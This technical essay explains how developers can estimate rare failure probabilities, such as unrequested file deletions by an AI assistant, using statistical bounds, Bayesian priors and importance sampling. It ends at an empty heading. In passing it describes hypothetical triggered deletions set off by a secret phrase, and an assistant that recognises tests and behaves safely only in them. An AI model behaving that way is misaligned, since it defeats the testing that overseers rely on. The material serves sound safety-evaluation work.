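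Frequencies can be a misleading test of a reasoner's probabilities when many statements depend on the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which the first statement depends on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner who cannot calculate the digits should give every statement a probability of 0.5. But if a digit that determines a billion statements turns out to be even, all billion are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. Likewise, a single defect can determine whether the assistant deletes a file on millions of similar inputs. A developer who gave that defect a probability of 0.5 may have been reasonable, even though the assistant then deletes a file on all of those inputs or on none.

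### Non-dogmatism

Logical inductors also have a property called *non-dogmatism*. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its price does not approach 0 or 1. To see why, suppose the price did approach 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but it would collect more and more shares. Since the axioms cannot refute the statement, each share might still be worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

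This resembles Cromwell's rule, but the guarantee does not cover what a model does on a particular input. Running the model proves or refutes any statement about that, so the statement's probability must end at 0 or 1. Until then, the relevant result is the one about frequencies.

Non-dogmatism also constrains prices only in the limit. A natural extension of Cromwell's rule would forbid probabilities of 0 and 1 for any statement that nobody has yet proven or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors can break this extended rule. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0 and leave the other days alone, it is still a logical inductor. A price of 0 is harmless in the long run because the next day's price, unlike a Bayesian posterior, does not have to be a multiple of the previous one.

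### The limits of logical induction

The day 23 example also shows the criterion's main practical weakness. Its guarantees all concern what happens eventually, and we can change the prices on any finite number of days without violating it. A developer therefore cannot use it to judge whether today's credence of 0.01 is too high or too low.

No program can calculate in general how long "eventually" is. If one could calculate, for every provable statement, a deadline after which its price stays above 99 cents, and do the same for any other margin, we could decide whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof, and succeeds if the statement is provable. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the deadline when the price is still too low. It succeeds if the statement is not provable, because non-dogmatism keeps the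 final price below 1. But logicians have shown that no program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It runs through an ever-growing collection of traders, and it does not prioritise the questions a developer cares about, such as those about deletions, over every other statement in arithmetic.

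Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have useful probabilities for mathematical statements without being logically omniscient, and that many of the properties we want those probabilities to have follow from a single requirement about bets. It does not give the probability that a particular model will delete a file.

### One run settles one input

A developer can find out what the model outputs for a single input by running it under controlled conditions, which takes seconds and requires no theory of logical uncertainty. Afterwards, the developer's credence in a given output can be as close to 0 or 1 as their trust in the computer allows.

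Nobody can check a statement about all inputs by running the model on each one. With the earlier vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had run the model on a billion of these prompts per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10^107 prompts, which is less than one in every 10^4,893.

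"The assistant does not delete a file on any possible input" is still a mathematical statement with a definite answer, because the list of inputs is finite. A single deletion would refute it, but someone who can only run the model would have to try every input to prove it. Logical induction guarantees that the probability assigned to this statement converges to 0 or 1, but if the reasoner has to wait for all the runs, in practice this will never happen.

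Random testing provides little evidence about such a statement. Suppose the assistant deletes a file whenever a prompt contains one particular sequence of ten tokens. The sequence can start at any of 991 positions, and the other 990 tokens can be anything, so about 10^4,953 prompts contain it. Yet the probability that a prompt of randomly chosen tokens contains it is only about 10^-47. The developer could run 10,000 such prompts, or a billion, and would almost certainly not find one that triggers a deletion. Having the weights helps only if the developer can do something with them other than run the model.

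A developer also cannot get a credence for all inputs by treating them as independent. Even if the developer's credence in a deletion were only 10^-100 for each input, the expected number of inputs that lead to a deletion would be 10^4,900, and independence would make at least one practically certain. To have a credence of 1/2 that no input leads to a deletion, the developer would need a credence of less than 10^-5,000 for each input. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the standard axioms of set theory, which form an infinite list. If a reasoner gave each axiom a probability of 1/2 and treated them as independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0. Logical inductors avoid this by giving the whole list a positive probability if it is consistent.

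The developer has to base a reasonable credence about the assistant's behaviour on explanations that cover many inputs at once. They might give some credence to training having left no tendency to delete files unasked, and some to a rare phrase triggering such deletions. Tests can shift credence between explanations, but finding no unrequested deletions is almost equally likely under these two. Studying the model's internals may distinguish them better, and a proof could cover all inputs without running the model on each.

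Most of the 10^5,000 possible prompts are meaningless strings that no user will ever type. A developer who knew the billion deployment tasks in advance could run the model on all of them, using about as much computing power as the deployment itself. But that list does not exist before release, so the developer can only run the model on a sample of tasks resembling those users will submit, and infer the failure rate for the rest.

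## How low a probability can tests without a failure support?

After n independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the file assistant and its 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 × 10^-4, or about one deletion in 3,300 tasks. A developer who states a much lower rate is relying on something other than the number of clean tests.

### The 3/n bound

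An assistant with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For a 99% bound, ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 replaces ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, so the bound is 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists how many runs without a failure an engineer needs to support a given claim. A claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 such runs at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%.

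The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate above the bound had at most a 5% probability of passing all the tests. It does not justify a 95% credence that an assistant that passed has a rate below the bound, because that credence should also depend on how common assistants with higher rates were before testing. Suppose a training method produces 10,000 assistants, of which 9,900 delete a file on one task in 3,000 and the other 100 never do. Each of the 9,900 has about a 3.6% probability of passing 10,000 tests, so about 353 of them pass, along with the 100 that never delete a file. About 78% of the assistants that pass therefore have a failure rate above the 95% bound.

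The bound is also far too high for a large deployment. Keeping the risk of at least one deletion in a billion tasks to 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes 300 billion tests without a failure, or 300 for every task.

### The rule of succession

To turn a clean result into a credence, a developer needs a prior. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest one in 1774, spreading credence evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. Under this uniform prior, the probability that k tests will all pass is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). The definition of conditional probability then gives

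P(the next m uses pass | n tests passed) = P(all n + m pass) / P(the first n pass) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, the next use passes with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) and fails with probability 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's *rule of succession*. After 10,000 clean tests, the probability of a deletion on the next task is 1 in 10,002. The probability that a billion further tasks all pass is 10,001/1,000,010,001, or about 10^-5, so this developer should be 99.999% sure that some user will lose a file.

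A developer who treated p as known to be 1/10,002 would calculate the probability of a clean deployment as below 10^-43,000. The rule of succession gives 10^-5 because it allows for p being much lower. Nearly all of that 10^-5 comes from failure rates of a few in a billion or less.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote an early critic, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. In 1847 he calculated that if 100 cases have all had the same result and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest having that result too. He accepted the calculation but thought it didn't match how people reason, because they usually know more than the list of cases. For example, someone who strongly believes that nature follows uniform laws can use a single case to support a general conclusion.

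Someone who starts with the uniform prior can also read the 95% bound more simply, as 95% credence that p is below it. After n clean tests, their credence that p is below b is 1 − (1 − b)^(n+1), which is 95% when b is about 3/n. Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. That is correct under the uniform prior, but not for the developer of the 10,000 assistants above.

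### A failure rate of exactly 0

The uniform prior, like any smooth prior, gives a failure rate of exactly 0 a credence of 0. Tests without a failure never change that, since the formula above gives 0 for every n when b = 0. They only raise the credence in rates near 0. For example, 10,000 such tests raise the credence in a rate below 1 in 100 billion from 10^-11 to 10^-7.

A system with N possible inputs has N + 1 possible failure rates. If each rate gets equal credence, the credence that the system never fails starts above zero, but testing barely raises it. If n different inputs, picked at random, have passed, the probability that all N pass is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With 10^5,000 possible prompts and 10,000 tests, that is about 10^-4,996. The philosopher C. D. Broad found this problem in 1918. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) quotes Harold Jeffreys's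 later summary, that a general rule would not become probable "until nearly the whole of the class had been sampled".

Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed in 1921 to give the general rule a credence of its own. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to turn this into a concrete alternative to Laplace's rule, in 1932. Suppose a developer gives a credence of 1/2 to p = 0 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. A clean result has probability 1 if p is 0 and 1/(n + 1) otherwise, so the posterior for p = 0 is

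(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the same number that Laplace's rule gives, but here it is the probability that the assistant will never fail, not just that it will pass the next test. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out that this probability approaches 1 as the number of tests grows but never reaches it after a finite number. The developer can therefore follow Cromwell's rule and still become nearly sure that the assistant will never fail.

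### The probability of perfection

In software engineering, the credence that a program will never fail is its *probability of perfection*. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, used it to connect two ways of assessing critical programs. Some engineers run a program on realistic inputs and estimate its failure rate. Others use inspections, systematic tests and proofs to argue that it has no faults. If P_perf is the probability of perfection, then

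P(no failure in m uses) = P_perf + (1 − P_perf) × P(no failure in m uses | not perfect).

Because the first term does not depend on m, the probability of at least one failure is never more than 1 − P_perf, however long people use the program. A developer with good grounds for a P_perf of 0.99 could state a risk of at most 1% over a billion tasks, or a trillion, without estimating a failure rate.

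Bertolino and Strigini count a program as correct only if it handles every possible input correctly. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) counts a program as perfect if it never fails in a specific operating environment, which corresponds to p = 0. An assistant that deletes files only in response to a phrase no user will ever type is perfect by Zhao's definition but incorrect by Bertolino and Strigini's.

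In the file-deletion example, suppose the developer gives p = 0 a prior of 0.1. If L is the probability of a clean result for an assistant that is not perfect, Bayes' theorem gives

P(p = 0 | clean result) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × L).

The posterior now depends on how the developer distributes the other 0.9. If the developer spreads it evenly from 0 to 1, L is 1/10,001 and the posterior is 0.999. If the developer places it all at p = 10^-6, L is 0.990 and the posterior is 0.101. The test results and the prior for perfection are the same in both cases. The table adds the plain uniform prior and one for someone who is unsure of p's order of magnitude, which treats each power of ten between 10^-12 and 1 as equally likely.

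| Prior for p | Posterior for p = 0 | Deletion on the next task | At least one deletion in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 0.99999 |
| 0.1 at 0, the rest uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 9.0 × 10^-8 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 at 0, the rest at 10^-6 | 0.101 | 9.0 × 10^-7 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 at 0, the rest even across powers of ten | 0.147 | 4.8 × 10^-6 | 0.55 |

The second row looks reassuring only because its alternative to perfection, a uniform distribution over failure rates, is so implausible. That distribution puts nine tenths of its probability on failure rates above 10%, but no developer would have expected an assistant that bad to reach the final tests. Ten thousand tests without a failure rule out those rates, which leaves nearly all the remaining probability on perfection.

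Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. They describe the failure rates of imperfect programs by a family of priors with a parameter α, in which the average failure rate is 1/(α + 1). Running n tests without a failure multiplies the odds that the program is perfect by n/α + 1. With α = 1, the uniform prior, 10,000 clean tests multiply the odds by 10,001. With α = 1,000,000, an average failure rate of about one in a million, they multiply the odds by 1.01. Clean tests are therefore strong evidence of perfection only if they far outnumber the tests an imperfect program would typically need to produce a failure.

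The developer also has to justify the 0.1. Bertolino and Strigini suggest using statistics on similar programs, such as how many of a company's earlier products had no defects. They think a probability of perfection above 90% could be plausible for an extremely simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or when perfection means only being free of a kind of failure that a proof has excluded. A language model with billions of weights is not a simple program, and the deletions that users reported with GPT-5.6 are another reason for a low prior for any similar assistant.

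Even if a P_perf of 0.99 is justified, the program still needs testing, because P_perf doesn't measure how badly the program would behave if it is imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system. Engineers had developed it for very high reliability, but it had a defect that was certain to destroy the rocket. A single realistic test would have revealed the defect.

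### Reactors, airliners and cars

Whether a low failure rate is enough depends on how often people will use the system. Bertolino and Strigini compare a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, a flight-critical system in one type of airliner, and a critical system in a popular car. For each, they calculate the probability of no failure over the whole lifetime, given the failure rate per use.

| System | Uses over its lifetime | p = 10^-9 | p = 10^-8 | p = 10^-7 | p = 10^-6 | p = 10^-3 |
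|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown (2 uses a year for 30 years) | 60 | 0.99999994 | 0.9999994 | 0.999994 | 0.99994 | 0.94 |
| Airliner (400 aircraft, 300 flights a year, 30 years) | 3.6 million | 0.9964 | 0.965 | 0.698 | 0.027 | about 0 |
| Car (1 million cars, 300 trips a year, 10 years) | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the reactor system has a 94% probability of a lifetime without failure. The car system has only a 5% probability of this, even at a failure rate of 1 in a billion. The file assistant, with its billion tasks, falls between the airliner and the car.

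The 3/n bound can be used to calculate how many tests each system needs. For a 90% probability of no failure in m uses, the failure rate must be below about 0.105/m. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes about 28 tests without a failure for every expected use, or 1,700 tests for the reactor system, 100 million for the airliner, 85 billion for the car and 28 billion for the file assistant. Only the reactor system needs a modest number of tests. For the others, Bertolino and Strigini consider it worthwhile to argue from the probability of perfection, although they admit that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to obtain.

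### The infeasibility arguments

Two papers from the early 1990s argued that engineers cannot show by testing that a system's failure rate is as low as they want for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

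Waiting time is less of an obstacle for an AI model because a developer can run many copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an aircraft system. At one minute per task, the 300 billion clean tests from the earlier calculation would take one copy of the file assistant about 570,000 years and a million copies about seven months. The developer would still have to pay for 300 times as much computing as the deployment uses and find 300 billion realistic tasks.

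Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. With a prior meant to represent ignorance, they find that a program that has run for some time without failure has a 50% probability of running for as long again. Suppose an engineer wants a 1,000-hour test without failure to support a 50% probability that the next failure is more than a million hours away. The engineer must already assign this a probability of 45.8% before the test in one of their examples, and 49.9% in another.

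Fixing the faults that tests reveal improves a program, but each further improvement takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini analyse data from the debugging of a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the mean time to the next failure after 40 failures and fixes, and 71 times after 130. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

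A fix can introduce new faults, so the earlier tests are not direct evidence about the repaired program. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the version of the software that the claim covers. This is a serious restriction for a trained model, because further training to stop one kind of deletion may adjust weights that affect every task, whereas a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines.

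Testing two safeguards separately establishes their combined failure rate only if their failures are independent. Suppose an assistant writes an unrequested delete command on 1 task in 10,000, and a separate checking program misses 1 such command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a deletion gets through on 1 task in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that confirming independence at such low rates takes about as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too. A checking model trained on data similar to the assistant's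 could also tend to fail on the same tasks as the assistant.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Each row of the table of priors requires a complete prior, with a credence for every range of p. Few people have such detailed opinions, and the details they add to complete the prior can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, such additions "risk dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs from the assessor. It then searches all priors consistent with these beliefs for the one that gives the most conservative conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes.

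Suppose the file assistant's developer wants to claim that p is at most 10^-4, and has only one belief to start from, a credence of 0.9 that p is at most 10^-5. We can find the worst prior in two steps:

1. The 0.9 has to lie somewhere between 0 and 10^-5. A clean result is least likely at the top of this range, so the worst prior puts all of it at 10^-5.
2. The other 0.1 has to lie above 10^-5. It does the most damage just above 10^-4, where the claim is false but a clean result is still as likely as it can be.

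The 10,000 clean tests have a probability of 0.905 at the lower rate and 0.368 at the higher one. The posterior for the claim is

(0.905 × 0.9) / (0.905 × 0.9 + 0.368 × 0.1) ≈ 0.957.

Every other prior that fits the stated belief gives a posterior at least this high. If the developer had kept a prior probability of 0.9 at 10^-5 but spread the remaining 0.1 evenly between 10^-5 and 1, the posterior would have been 0.999995. Most of that apparent certainty would have come from a choice the developer had no reason to make.

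A justified prior can still reduce the number of tests needed. In this example, about 27,000 tests without a failure raise the worst-case posterior to 0.99, compared with the 46,000 that Ladkin and Littlewood require for a 99% bound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible level if confidence in their reliability is already relatively high.

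The method also shows which of the earlier results depended on a favourable prior. Suppose the developer's only belief is a credence of 0.1 in p = 0, and the claim is that p is below 10^-6. The worst prior puts the other 0.9 at exactly 10^-6, which gives the posterior of 0.101 calculated above. If the claim is that p is exactly 0, the other 0.9 can lie arbitrarily close to 0, so the tests provide no guaranteed support beyond the original 0.1. The second claim is stronger than necessary for practical purposes, since a failure rate of 10^-15 would cause an average of only a millionth of a deletion in a billion tasks. Zhao develops a notion of "quasi-perfection" for failure rates this close to 0.

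The result is conservative only about the prior, so an assessor can still be too optimistic about the data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They find that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

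Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release self-driving cars in stages, with each stage small enough for the evidence so far to support. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of succession gives a probability of only 10^-5 that the next billion tasks will all pass, but 0.99 that the next 100 will. If those 100 pass, the developer has more evidence for the next stage. However, the early users bear the risk of failures that the tests could not rule out.

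### Repeated and similar tests

All these formulas assume that n counts independent draws from the operational distribution. Rerunning a deterministic model on the same input under the same conditions adds no evidence, because the result will be the same. If the 10,000 tests were 100 different prompts run 100 times each, n would be 100 and the 95% bound would be 3%, not 0.03%. When the software samples tokens at random, repeated runs provide evidence, but only about those 100 prompts.

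Similar prompts cause a milder version of this problem. A developer might generate 10,000 tasks from 50 templates by changing the file names. If the assistant treats all tasks from one template alike, the tests provide little more evidence than 50 independent ones would, and the bound is about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

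Ladkin and Littlewood also require that testers detect every failure. If an automatic grader notices only half of all deletions, 10,000 tests with no reported deletion support an upper bound of 6 × 10^-4 on the failure rate, instead of 3 × 10^-4.

### Differences between tests and real use

The distribution of test inputs has to match the operational distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two be identical. They give the example of a program that stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The program's operating records don't include this combination because the maintainers didn't count maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the combination, the program will fail there, even though the inputs match the old records in every other respect.

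Suppose 1% of the file assistant's real tasks involve a shared network folder and none of the tests did. Tests without a failure then limit the failure rate only on the other 99% of tasks, to about 3 × 10^-4. The assistant could still delete a file every time a task involves a network folder, which would make the overall failure rate just over 1%. Rarer kinds of task matter when a developer wants to claim a lower rate. A claim of 1 in 100 billion could be wrong because of a situation that arises in only a few tasks in 100 billion.

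Users can also change the distribution on purpose. Suppose the assistant deletes files only when a request contains a certain phrase that normally occurs once in a billion tasks. Someone posts the phrase online, and 10,000 people try it. The deployment now has about 10,000 deletions instead of one. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a similar danger in a footnote, where an insider who knows how to trigger the maintenance mode could keep a program out of action almost continuously. Random tests measure how often users cause a failure by accident, which can be very different from how easily someone can cause one on purpose.

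### Models that recognise tests

Ordinary programs can behave differently in tests because the inputs differ. A language model may also pick up signs that its input is a test, such as an artificial scenario or an empty folder with a convenient name, and behave differently for that reason. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, so tests of a file assistant may be easier to recognise than tests of a chatbot.

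The experiment shows that models could recognise many tests when asked, not that they behaved better in them. But even a small probability that a model does so limits what clean tests can establish. Suppose a developer has a prior of 0.1 that the assistant deletes a file on 1 in 1,000 real tasks, and otherwise considers it safe. If the assistant behaves the same way in tests, 10,000 clean tests reduce this probability to about 5 in a million. Now suppose the developer thinks that an assistant with this defect would have a 5% probability of recognising every test and deleting nothing in it. A clean result then has a probability of at least 0.05 even if the defect is present, and the posterior is

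(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0055.

This is about 1,100 times as high as before, and a million more clean tests of the same kind would not reduce it further. To lower it, the developer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence that does not come from its behaviour in tests. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6, should leave fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do. But if the assistant uses tools, the developer also has to imitate the user's files and the results of every command.

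## Can the probability of a behaviour be estimated when it has almost never been seen?

Developers can sometimes estimate such a probability because they can measure more about a model than whether it passed a test. Suppose two assistants each pass 10,000 tests. In one test, the first assigns a delete command a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the second assigns it 1 in a trillion. Both have the same test results and the same 3/n bound, but the first came much closer to deleting a file.

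Researchers have used this extra information in three ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The model, an altered copy that misbehaves more often, and a judge that recognises the behaviour | The probability of the behaviour on one input |
| Extrapolation | The probability of the behaviour on each of a few hundred or thousand test inputs | A forecast of the highest probability among many more inputs |
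| Estimates from internals | The weights and a mathematical description of the inputs | The probability of the behaviour over all those inputs |

### Importance sampling

Take one fixed request to a file assistant that samples its tokens at random. Let p(x) be the probability that the assistant gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered copy gives it. The judge is a program that sets h(x) to 1 if x contains an unrequested deletion and to 0 otherwise. The developer draws N answers from the copy and calculates

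estimate = (1/N) × [h(x_1) × p(x_1)/q(x_1) + … + h(x_N) × p(x_N)/q(x_N)].

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of an answer, and it corrects for the copy's bad behaviour. The copy gives the answer x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) × h(x) × p(x)/q(x) = h(x) × p(x) on average. These contributions, summed over all answers, equal the original assistant's probability of a deletion, so the average over many repetitions approaches that probability.

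Suppose this probability is 1 in a million, and the copy deletes a file in one answer out of five. If the copy makes every answer that deletes a file 200,000 times as likely, each of those answers has a weight of 1/200,000, or 5 × 10^-6. About 200 of every 1,000 answers from the copy will delete a file, so the estimate from 1,000 answers is about 200 × 5 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-6.

The method requires that the copy can produce every deleting answer that the assistant can. In symbols, q(x) must be above 0 wherever p(x) × h(x) is. Top-k or top-p sampling may break this condition by excluding unlikely tokens from the copy's answers, and the estimate will then be too low on average.

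A copy that meets the condition can still be a poor one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If μ is the true probability and r is the copy's probability of showing the behaviour, then

variance of the estimate / μ² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large if the copy rarely misbehaves. In the second term, D measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of different deleting answers, and D is 0 if the copy multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example, D is 0 and r is 0.2, so the standard error is about 6% of the true value. Sampling from the assistant itself would need 250 million answers for the same precision.

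It is hard to keep D small for long answers, because the weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is only 1.05, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 17,000.

A large D can also go undetected. Suppose the assistant deletes files in two ways. It writes a delete command with probability 10^-6, and it overwrites a file with an empty one with probability 9 × 10^-6, for a total of 10^-5. The copy writes delete commands with probability 0.2 but overwrites files with probability only 10^-6. In 999 out of 1,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 answers contains no overwriting, and the estimate is about 10^-6, ten times too low. In the remaining attempt, one overwriting answer with a weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 0.009, which is 900 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but the developer makes only one attempt. The weights in a typical sample all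 look alike, so the developer cannot detect the problem from them. Yang and colleagues point out that observed weights cannot show whether a copy covers the kinds of failure it has not produced.

### Tests of importance sampling

Angell and colleagues made the earlier comparison between greedy and repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests, then used importance sampling. The table gives their results for all five models. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

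| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are not failure rates, because a request with only a 1 in 10,000 probability of a harmful answer each time has a 63% probability of producing at least one in 10,000 answers. But the column does show how many requests that can produce harmful answers are missed when only one answer is drawn. The number of answers drawn can even change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had drawn about 1,000 answers per request.

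Angell and colleagues then estimated the probability for each request from an altered copy. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10^-4. An ordinary sample of 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including a behaviour that rare.

The comparison is less informative for rarer events. If 10 of 10,000 ordinary answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true probability already runs from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. The researchers also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, which is too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. The study also covers sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and made-up facts, where the advantage over ordinary sampling was again greater for rarer behaviour.

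Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on rarer events. At a probability of 10^-9, ordinary sampling needs about 10^11 answers for a standard error of 10%, so they chose events whose probabilities they could check in another way. In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. The model computes a probability for that token at every step of an ordinary run, even if it isn't picked. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an estimate that is correct on average. For example, a five-token run in which the token never appears but has a probability of 2 × 10^-10 at each step contributes 10^-9.

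The developer of the file assistant could use this check directly if every deletion had to begin with a token that names a delete tool. The check works badly when a deletion becomes likely only after a rare earlier step. Suppose the assistant has a one-in-a-million probability of mistaking the user's home folder for a temporary one, and almost always deletes the folder after making that mistake. In nearly every run, the assistant identifies the folder correctly and gives the delete token a tiny probability, so the sum misses the main risk.

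Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events and two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and obtained useful estimates of probabilities down to 10^-9. For single-token events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of preparing the copy. On the smaller model, they drew 128 answers per estimate. For events with probabilities below 10^-7, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

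Yang and colleagues chose these events, which are not dangerous in themselves, because they could verify the probabilities. They consider finding realistic, rare and verifiable events a research topic of its own. They also object that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the behaviour to start with, which can be as hard to obtain as the estimate.

Estimation is also harder for a file assistant because one task can involve many commands and thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend the method to conversations, but the developer would have to simulate how users respond, and the weights would multiply across turns.

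### Sampling inputs for a deterministic model

With greedy sampling and a fixed input, the model can give only one answer, so there is nothing to estimate by sampling. But importance sampling also works on inputs, and it leaves the model unchanged. In the formula, p(x) becomes the probability that the input x arrives, and q(x) becomes its probability under a distribution that favours inputs likely to cause the behaviour.

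In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated such probabilities for the tokens mentioned earlier that rarely rank first, using language models with one, two and four layers. They allowed each method 65,536 (2^16) runs of the model. For the rarest tokens, the probability of seeing the token rank first even once in that many ordinary runs is less than 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

Later work in the same setting divides a rare event into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes the event's probability as a product of conditional probabilities. Each is the probability that an input reaches the next higher level of some score, given that it has reached the level below. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to models whose weights they cannot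 see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One rare behaviour that has been studied is producing an extremely long answer. Suppose a tester starts with 100 random prompts and keeps the 10 with the longest answers. The tester then makes small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as long as the shortest of those 10 answers, until there are 100 prompts again. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 30 of the 100 prompts exceed the target length after four rounds, the estimate is 0.1^4 × 0.3, or 3 × 10^-5. This takes a few hundred runs, whereas ordinary sampling would find about one such prompt in 33,000.

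The procedure needs a score for how close each prompt comes to producing the behaviour. If the behaviour is giving a long answer, the score can be the answer's length. Yang and colleagues give the deletion of important data as an example of a well-defined event that may have no natural measure of progress. The developer could count risky commands, but an assistant can delete a folder with its first command, before the count has risen.

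### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

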